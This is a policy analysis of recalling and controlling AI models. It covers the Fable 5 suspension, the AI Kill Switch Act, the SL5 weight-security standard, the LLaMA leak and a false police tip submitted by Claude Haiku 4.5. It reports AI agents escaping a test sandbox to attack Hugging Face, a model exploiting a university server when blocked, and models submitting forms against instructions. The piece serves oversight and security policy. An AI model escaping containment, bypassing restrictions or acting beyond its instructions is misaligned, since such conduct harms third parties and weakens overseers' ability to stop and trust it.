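Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models kept working, and the error message recommended one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. A person could switch in seconds, but a program set to call Fable 5 by name would fail unless it had a fallback or someone changed the setting. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a British member of parliament as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5.

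Customers had little contractual protection. Spencer Fane points out that many contracts offer credits for short outages and a right to terminate after very long ones, but that an 18-day suspension fell between the two. The think tank CEPA argues that the order hurt the people defending computer systems, who were using the models to find flaws before attackers did.

The disruption was probably mild for a shutdown on this scale, because customers had only three days to build on the new models. Withdrawing a model that a hospital had relied on for a year would be much more harmful.

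### What withdrawal leaves in place

Anthropic could withdraw the models by refusing requests at its own servers, because customers never had the weights. Rozenshtein (2026) makes this point about the weights in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, when discussing what an export control could cover. Anthropic could not withdraw a model this way if it had published the weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

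Refusing new requests does not undo what a model has already done. A customer who had Fable 5 write a program on June 10 still had the program on June 13. If an agent running on Fable 5 had sent an email or deleted a record, the suspension did not reverse it. Suspending a model can also cause damage by interrupting an agent partway through a task, for example by leaving a customer's database only partly moved to a new system.

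The exploit code in Amazon's report also survived the shutdown. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. If the suspicion was right, the group still knew about any vulnerabilities it had found, and the remedy was to repair the affected software. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so its staff might have been able to help by looking up the model's responses to a suspicious account.

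Withdrawal also has little effect if another model can do the same thing. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government's stated worry was broader. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries would use the models. Anthropic's tests covered a single jailbreak, so they cannot rule out a worse one that nobody has found.

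### The legal basis of the June order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a license to export something. The letter takes effect without public rulemaking. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

It is much less clear whether answering a prompt releases any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because regulators have usually treated a release as handing over the technology itself, such as source code, and a Fable 5 user sees only an answer. Commerce could reply that distillation lets competitors copy some of a model's abilities from its answers. But the rule on exports to foreign nationals inside the US exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though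 engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The essay argues that there is no reason to treat a model's answers more strictly.

Rozenshtein finds the government's legal framework plausible on its face but has doubts about remote access too. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. A company challenged the June order in court on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

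The order's procedural safeguards were as weak as its legal basis. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau that administers export controls told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require it. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contained no criteria for reimposing them and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in a statute.

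### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create such a process. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, valued at cloud prices. It would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update both definitions annually.

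DHS would have 90 days after the bill became law to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more output;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

In writing the rules, DHS would have to consider graduated measures that match the severity and immediacy of a risk, but it could decide not to require them. A company might slow a model down, give it less computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. In June, disabling Fable 5's help with security work might have addressed the government's concern and left most customers unaffected.

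The emergency power has a stricter condition. DHS could order a company to act only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. DHS would have to keep its order proportionate to the incident.

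A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did). Investigators could then run the model under controlled conditions and compare its behavior with the records. The preserved weights would still need protection from theft and unauthorized use. The company would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review.

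An appeal would not delay the shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Keeping the order in force makes sense when a model is doing harm, since a legal dispute would otherwise lengthen the time it takes to stop it. But a mistaken order could keep a harmless model offline for a week before DHS had to respond.

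Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that defied an emergency order for 18 days, the length of the June controls, could owe up to $360 million.

The bill sets no maximum stopping time and requires no drills, although DHS might add both in its rules. The penalties might not lead companies to test their switches either, because a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company could discover during an emergency that its switch was broken, repair it two weeks later and owe nothing for the defect. Outsiders might never learn of the failure, because nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from public-records laws.

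At the start of December 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3, after which a member would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve then, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will chair their caucus. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge that it is still unclear what form the new majority's AI legislation will take.

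### Whether the bill would have applied in July

The sponsors' press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to both the June suspension and the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but the bill's text is poorly suited to the intrusion.

The bill may not cover the main model in the attack, which was an unreleased research model. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude this model. A broader reading is possible because the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of the computing used to develop it. OpenAI would qualify as a company under the bill because it sells other models, and its duties might then extend to any sufficiently expensive model it runs. The case for covering the other model in the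 attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is stronger because Spencer Fane reports that OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 to approved customers by mid-July.

The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. An event is a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the test an internal evaluation.

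DHS could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's production servers were not part of one. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other" structured testing, which the bill leaves undefined and which presumably doesn't require a controlled environment. DHS has the better argument about the exclusion's purpose, which is surely to let companies provoke bad behavior safely, not to excuse attacks on third parties. But OpenAI's reading of the text is reasonable, and the dispute should not have to be settled during an emergency.

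An incident must already have occurred, but an AI system's pursuit of an unintended goal can count as one even if it causes no damage. If the testing exclusion did not apply, DHS could have acted once the agents escaped, weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

DHS would first have had to know about the escape. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a report would have been due by August 4. By then the source code had been gone for three weeks, and OpenAI had already shut down the last known checkpoint. If the 15 days had started on June 27, when on-call staff traced a port sweep to the agents, the report would have been due on July 12, hours before the code was taken. DHS would have had several weeks to act only if the 15 days had started in late May, when a team first saw agents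 on the internet.

The duty to maintain a switch might have helped more than the power to order its use. The duty applies whether or not an incident has occurred, so the testing exclusion does not limit it. In July, OpenAI needed about ten days to reach the last checkpoint, and in August it was still developing a tool to halt all evaluations of one type. A rule requiring a company-wide means of stopping every expensive model, released or not, would have addressed that weakness.

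A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. The bill would allow action before an incident, but it might not have covered the July intrusion either, because the agents' early actions looked more like a security lapse than an approaching catastrophe.

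### Abuse of the power and dependence on a model

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that no law currently guarantees that companies can stop their most powerful systems. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares the requirement to brakes, which let people drive fast. He thinks developers who can reliably stop their agents will release them sooner and win customers in higher-risk fields. The July delays support the first argument. The second is plausible, but it depends on whether customers can tell a reliable switch from an untested one.

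DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises the objections that the government would still depend on private companies to shut models down and that future models might learn to bypass the switch. If DHS operated the switch directly, the government would depend less on the companies, but intruders who compromised that one system could stop several companies' models.

The June suspension is the best evidence about possible abuse. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of its models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, publicly wondered whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Officials denied a link to the Pentagon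 dispute and described the order as a last resort after the company refused to act. They told Axios that they had not restricted other companies' models because none matched Mythos's abilities. These accounts do not establish the motive, which is hard for outsiders to determine because the order had no published criteria.

The bill would improve on this by defining incidents, requiring DHS to report each order to Congress and giving companies access to a court. But DHS would have to consult the other two officials but would not need their agreement, which is a weaker check than the two-party rule many companies apply to their own engineers. A jailbreak like the one in June would probably not count as a covered incident, and the bill leaves export controls as they are, so a future administration could bypass the new safeguards by sending another letter.

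Nolan quotes Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warning that the June action might discourage laboratories from being open with the government. Fear of a shutdown order could also make companies less candid in the bill's 15-day reports, since a company that reported an incident would be supplying the evidence for an order against itself.

Foreign governments have no say in such an order, even if their hospitals or companies depend on the model. After the June suspension, former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. A customer can reduce the risk by keeping a second model ready, preferably from another company. Greenberg Traurig cautions that a replacement may need its own checks on data handling, validation and industry rules, so a hospital that waits until the shutdown to choose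 one could be without a usable model until those checks are finished.

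## The SL5 standard: combining the measures in one design

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June would not have stopped a foreign intelligence service from using a stolen copy of the weights. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way to prevent such a theft. It puts the weights in a closed zone and combines a cap on outgoing data with approval by two people and close monitoring.

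### RAND's security levels

SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels that the think tank RAND defined in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 2 is meant to stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 covers those agencies' top-priority operations. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND mapped 38 types of attack and estimated how feasible each one was. The draft SL5 standard compares a level 5 operation to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise well ahead of anything public and a budget of up to $1 billion. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are not designed to stop attackers like these.

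The task force is a nonprofit project founded in March 2025. It thanks the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, among others, for their help, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse the result. The draft takes 43 controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls, and adds what an AI laboratory should do to meet each. Its building rules come from the requirements for rooms where US agencies handle classified intelligence. Later versions will also build on Impact Level 6, which *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information.

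This first version focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips. It therefore includes none of NIST's controls on audit logs or incident response, and it does not specify a kill switch. The task force expects laboratories to take most of the missing controls from existing government standards.

No leading laboratory appears to have announced adopting the standard. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading laboratories. The team's next steps include another version of the standard and cheaper designs, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach the full level of SL5 protection. IFP judges that the US would be years away from it even if the country's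 security depended on it tomorrow.

### The closed zone

The design has two layers. The outer layer, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It is where researchers work and less sensitive models run, and it can include several buildings joined by encrypted links. The inner layer consists of Weight Enclaves, groups of machines that hold the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave must fit in one building, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other.

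Like Anthropic's cap, a hardware limit on data leaving an enclave makes the weights slow to copy. The draft doesn't specify a figure for the limit. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the results people need to take out, and calls for other controls if that stops being true. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives.

People enter the secure area through a pair of interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Operations on weights need two approvals, at least one from a person with that clearance. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there.

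Sensors monitor the perimeter, and guards have 5 or 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, depending on how the site stores sensitive material. Other systems detect unusual traffic and hidden data. The chips must detect physical tampering and might respond by erasing their secrets. For other emergencies, the draft refers to NIST's general control on incident response without adapting it to a laboratory with many AI agents.

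### One experiment in the zone

Suppose an agent has to find out whether training on a public collection of mathematics problems would improve the protected model it runs on. Staff first download the collection to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for poisoned examples and malicious instructions, and quarantines anything suspicious for a person to review. The agent cannot fetch a missing file from the internet, because every new file has to go through the same screening.

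The agent's model runs in the enclave, but its experiments run on confined machines in the outer network, where the agent can write code and try it on a weaker model without a full human review. Training the protected model requires direct access to the weights, so the finished code has to go into the enclave after testing and signing. If the code fails there, the corrected version has to be tested and signed again.

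The new checkpoint stays in the enclave. A table of scores takes up a few kilobytes, so it easily fits under the cap. A full record of the model's internal calculations might take up terabytes, so the agent would have to analyze it inside the enclave and send out a summary.

The draft also suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. A laboratory that does this should run its chain-of-thought monitors inside the enclave. The draft doesn't explain how researchers would take results out of the outer network, for example to publish them.

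Physical separation would prevent some simple mistakes. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes cybersecurity tests in which an error left the environment connected to the internet. Four models reached outside systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A network without an outside cable cannot be left connected by mistake in this way. But Anthropic ran those tests with another company, so the zone would help only if the partner's test machines were inside it too.

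### What the measures have in common

Several of these protections may depend on the same parts. The table lists the main cases, assuming that a laboratory does no more to separate the protections than the draft specifies.

| Shared part | What a compromise could disable | What the draft requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Approvals, code signing and door controls | Split keys or approval by several people; chip identities stored in hardware | Whether doors, approvals and logs need separate identity systems |
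| Administrator | Approval rules, logs and monitoring | Two approvals for chosen operations; staff vetting | Which operations to choose; whether private vetting is adequate |
| Chip or software supplier | Memory protection and encryption | Signed firmware, inspections, and several suppliers where feasible | What is good enough when only one supplier is available |
| Network | Alerts, remote approvals and stop commands | Two encryption devices from different makers on links between buildings | Whether alarms and stop commands need a separate network |

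The hardware cap is the most independent of the measures because it does not check identity, so an attacker with a forged credential still gets the same slow connection. But larger transfers go out on drives, which require approvals. If one identity system handles everything, an attacker who controls it might create fake identities for both approvers and have a copy shipped out. Requiring two cleared people to be present makes this harder, and encrypting the drive helps if the attacker cannot get the key.

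The draft requires encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one maker's product does not expose the traffic. It has no similar requirement for the device that enforces the cap, although it treats the cap as the last defense. Adding a second limiter from another maker would probably cost little compared with the building.

Chips are a harder problem because a laboratory may have only one suitable supplier. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change a chip's firmware can disable its memory protection, its encrypted data paths and its ability to prove what software it is running. The chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so a thief with the manufacturer's signing key could disable all three. The cap would still slow the theft of weights if its own hardware were sound.

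In an AI-run laboratory, the protected model may be a shared part too. It might write the experiments, review the code and help screen incoming data, so one malicious file could mislead it in several of these roles. The draft recognizes that attackers may target models that review code, and it describes reliable detection of malicious content as an unsolved research problem. It also leaves measures specific to misaligned AI for later versions, on the grounds that defenses against state attackers already cover much of the same risk. That is reasonable for theft, since the cap slows an AI agent as well as a spy, but less convincing for sabotage, because an agent can corrupt a training run without sending any data out.

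Separation can also make stopping slower. An engineer at home cannot reach a network with no outside connection, so somebody has to be on site or travel there, as Facebook's engineers did in 2021.

### What the design would cost

Testing and signing would slow down ordinary research. If they take two hours per attempt and the code needs five attempts, the agent waits ten hours for an experiment that might otherwise take an afternoon. Training across several sites would be even harder, because the machines normally exchange updates throughout a run and each update can be as large as the model. For one type of training, the draft tentatively suggests exchanging updates once a day on drives, but it says that training across sites may be infeasible.

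A laboratory would also need at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks to keep two cleared people on site around the clock (2 × 168 ÷ 40 = 8.4), before allowing for holidays and illness. It would need shielded racks, and two encryption devices at each connection between buildings. It couldn't sell access to a protected model over the internet, because the zone has no outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues expect this restriction to matter less as models become more valuable for a company's own research.

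A company that accepted these burdens alone could fall behind its competitors. Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its stock market listing that training pauses could delay revenue and put it behind competitors. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that slowing development will take cooperation between companies and eventually between governments. A shared legal requirement would reduce the disadvantage. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards.

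The task force tries to limit the cost by separating preparation from use. Laboratories would build the facilities early and could then activate SL5 within six months of deciding they need it. The task force aims to have this option ready by 2028 or 2029. However, the draft quotes a January 2026 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be only one to two years from building its successors autonomously. If he is right, laboratories could need SL5 before it is ready.

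### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the decision and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks after incidents reported in July.

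Some of Anthropic's security work resembles parts of the SL5 design. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) describes highly restricted clusters for training and running the most sensitive models. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It was also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. This reduces its dependence on suppliers but increases its dependence on Claude, especially if Claude also reviews the code.

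Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay may have set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, because its other research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown and considers this a small gain, but the estimate is reassuring for a company worried about competition.

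Suppose a laboratory is nine months ahead of a rival and would lose that lead if the rival stole its weights. Giving up six weeks of the lead would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of theft by about 15 percentage points (6 weeks ÷ 39 weeks). If the delay were only three days, a reduction of about 1 percentage point would be enough. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model. Including it would strengthen the case for delay.

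The estimate measures only the delay in capabilities, not how much safer the weights became. It is also weak evidence about how much research time would be lost under SL5, which would slow everyday work for as long as it was in force. A 5% slowdown would add up to about 18 days a year, several times the estimated effect of Anthropic's delay.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that caution can help a company compete, because recruits choose employers for their responsible practices and rivals then copy those practices. But TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* reports that he acknowledged that holding back models had caused "costly delays".

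Outsiders cannot check how long the delay was. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The October 26 filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so some delay probably occurred. A published standard would give inspectors more definite things to check, such as whether the hardware cap is installed. For now, the SL5 draft lets a company's own security staff certify its buildings, and it does not settle how much assurance that provides compared with government accreditation.

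## Leaked weights and sent messages: cases where nothing could be recalled

The SL5 design tries to keep weights inside one building because their owner cannot retrieve them after they leave. The best-known example of such a leak is Meta's LLaMA family of language models. In early 2023, its weights went from restricted access to public download in a week.

### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations. Applicants had to accept a noncommercial license, and Meta approved them case by case. The models had between 7 and 65 billion parameters. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that LLaMA did better than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on all 20 tasks in one comparison.

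A week later, an anonymous user on the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package. According to CyberScoop, several torrents soon offered copies, and someone asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page.

A torrent has no central server to shut down. People who download a file also send pieces of it to others. Their software checks each piece against a published hash, so a copy assembled from strangers' computers is exact. At two bytes per parameter, the four models together took up about 240 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

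An egress cap would not have prevented the leak if it came from an approved recipient, because Meta was sending those people the weights on purpose. Approving each recipient gives limited protection when there are many. If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the weights on, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

Users also put copies of LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive shared one notice, which called a user's copy an unauthorized distribution and a copyright infringement. That copy went offline. The requests made LLaMA harder to find on mainstream sites and probably discouraged companies, which can be sued, from building products on it. They did not remove copies on private computers, any of which could supply a new torrent.

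People quickly made the models more useful. On March 10, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on a laptop. It stored each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the smallest model from about 14 GB to about 4 GB. Three days later, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions for less than $600. They published their data and code, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the work. Vicuna's developers, who also adapted LLaMA, initially published only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's, to respect Meta's license. Anyone who had LLaMA, with or without permission, could add the differences and get the full model.

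Some of this would have happened without the leak, because approved researchers had the weights too. The leak let hobbyists take part without asking Meta. No major harm appears to have been publicly traced to the leak, though a copy on a private computer leaves little evidence of how its owner uses it.

In July 2023 Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download, with permission for most commercial uses, so the leaked copies lost most of their importance less than five months after they appeared. In January 2024 the French company Mistral also had a leak, when an employee of an early-access customer posted a compressed version of an older model. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and suggested that the person hosting the model credit the company. A takedown would have achieved little because the weights were already out.

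Deliberate releases have provided better evidence of what people can do with weights. In 2023, researchers at Palisade removed most of the safety training from a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Meta could release a safer version but, unlike Anthropic with Fable 5, could not make anyone replace the old one.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. It had been coming up with example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that collects tips from the public.

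The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch. But the page described no suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes, and the model left the contact fields blank. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms.

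Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis might change its view. This explanation is plausible and matters for how Anthropic should retrain the model, but it would not have helped a detective, who would have seen only the words on the form.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police, who had not known about it, then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Officials have not explained why it was marked as spam. The blank contact fields may have contributed, in which case a more convincing tip might have got through.

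The police found no sign that anyone had entered their systems or compromised their data, but they called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay lasted 81 days, 72 to detect the incident and nine to notify the police. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that company representatives met the police the day after notifying them. By then, Anthropic had ended the automated test and added a validation step for future tests.

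The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. In another test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. The model submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model sent a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. When an error in a university's public analysis tool blocked Claude Mythos Preview, the model found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there.

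Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September. That seems right for the harm it has found, but Anthropic's safeguards played no part in keeping the impact of the police tip low.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its security and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behavior. An earlier suspension had covered only cybersecurity and some other high-risk tests. The company also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions.

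Anthropic's new detection and blocking tools stopped every reported case in its tests, but like OpenAI's monitors, they were tested with the benefit of hindsight. Cutting off the internet is more dependable because it doesn't require software to recognize a bad form. It also closes the gap in the government-form case, where a practice copy was safe only as long as the model used it. However, it makes tests less realistic. Search Engine Journal notes that public benchmarks for web search normally run on the live internet, so a company that tests offline may have trouble comparing its models with others.

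### Correcting a message before someone acts on it

A correction works by changing what the recipient believes. If Anthropic had told the police about the tip on July 19, a detective could have discarded it before spending time on it. A leaked copy of a model works equally well whatever its holder believes, so Meta had no comparable correction to send.

For a message, the time to completion runs until somebody acts on it in a way that cannot be reversed. The sender can estimate the risk if recipients are about equally likely to act on any given day. With *c* for the days before a correction arrives and *m* for the average number of days before someone acts,

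**chance that someone acts first = 1 − e^(−c/m)**

If the tip had reached investigators who took an average of 14 days to follow one up, there would have been a 99.7% chance that they acted before a correction arrived 81 days later. If Anthropic had found the tip immediately but still taken nine days to report it, the chance would have been 47%. A correction within a day would have reduced it to 7%. Notification speed therefore matters a lot once detection is fast. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that on October 9 Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, but it mentions no deadline.

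A correction also has to reach everyone who received the message. If a detective had forwarded the tip to three colleagues, Anthropic's notice to the department might have reached only one of them. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people keep relying on information after they learn it is false, so even a prompt correction may not remove all of the original message's influence.

Software that people or machines run automatically leaves even less time to recall it. Android Authority reports that in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a Claude model uploaded malware that 15 systems ran before it was removed. The removal prevented later downloads but did not help those 15 systems.

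A laboratory can gain time by delaying outgoing messages. Many email programs offer an "undo send" button by waiting several seconds before sending, so that the user can cancel. A gateway could hold agents' forms and emails for an hour while a monitor reads them. This would be too slow for a live conversation but acceptable for many research tasks. In July, however, an hour's delay would have helped only if something had been checking the queue.

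### Which disclosures an owner can neutralize

Some disclosures are easier to repair than leaked weights or sent messages. The table shows how much an owner can do after an outsider has a copy.

| What left | What the owner can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Replace them, so every stolen copy stops working | Anything the thief did before the replacement |
| Private test questions | Retire them and write new ones | Doubt about the scores of models that may have seen them |
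| Source code | Find and fix the flaws that it reveals | Knowledge of how the system works |
| Private personal data | Warn people and delete the copies it can find | Facts that the people concerned cannot change |
| Research methods | Take a known user to court | Knowledge that nobody can be made to forget |
| Model weights | Remove public copies and strengthen defenses against misuse | A working model with all its abilities |

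Credentials are at the top because their owner controls whether they still work. Once a service stops accepting a password, it makes no difference how many people have it.

Leaked personal data, such as a medical history, cannot be replaced the way a bank replaces a card number. Deleting most of the copies means fewer people will see the data, but it cannot restore secrecy if one hostile person keeps a copy.

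Research methods are similar. If the owner can identify the company that stole a method and prove the theft, a court can forbid the company from using it, but can't make its engineers forget which approach worked and which ones failed. The loss is smaller if competitors were about to find the method themselves.

Encrypting a weights file can make a stolen copy useless as long as the thief lacks the key. But this protects less than replacing a credential does, because changing the key later affects only the owner's copies. The stolen file still opens with the old key, so the owner has to destroy that key or keep it secret for as long as the model remains dangerous.

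### Whether stolen weights lose importance with time

Stolen weights lose commercial value over time. A company that steals a leading model saves the cost of training it and gains the owner's lead, but that lead shrinks as competitors release better models. If the lead is nine months and a cap stretches the theft to 200 days, only about ten weeks of the lead remain when the theft is complete. LLaMA fits this pattern, since few people had a reason to use the leaked version after Llama 2 came out.

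The argument is weaker for dangerous abilities. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon will give the same help in five years, even if better models exist by then. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta called the model outdated, and it may have been compared with the leading models of the time, but the researchers evidently still found it useful.

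An old model can become more dangerous for a while. Llama.cpp made LLaMA run on cheaper machines and Alpaca made it better at following instructions, and neither required Meta's help. A thief who can't afford to run a very large model today may be able to in a few years as chips improve.

Better defenses can reduce the danger from a stolen model, but how quickly they improve depends on the threat. Software companies can repair the flaws that a stolen hacking model would find, and they can use newer models to look for them. This makes the stolen model less useful against well-maintained systems, but hospitals and factories often keep old equipment that nobody updates. Defenses against a new disease take longer to develop and are harder to distribute than a software update.

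Suppose a stolen model creates a 1% chance of a serious attack in its first year. If defenses halve that chance every year, the total chance over ten years is about 2%. If the chance stays at 1% a year, the total is almost 10%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a laboratory should ask how fast defenses will improve before it decides that a past theft no longer matters.

How much a stolen model adds to the danger also depends on what other developers release. It adds little if equally capable models become free to download, although the danger itself remains. But if developers restrict models with dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, a stolen copy might remain the only unrestricted one for years, so careful release policies make a theft matter for longer.

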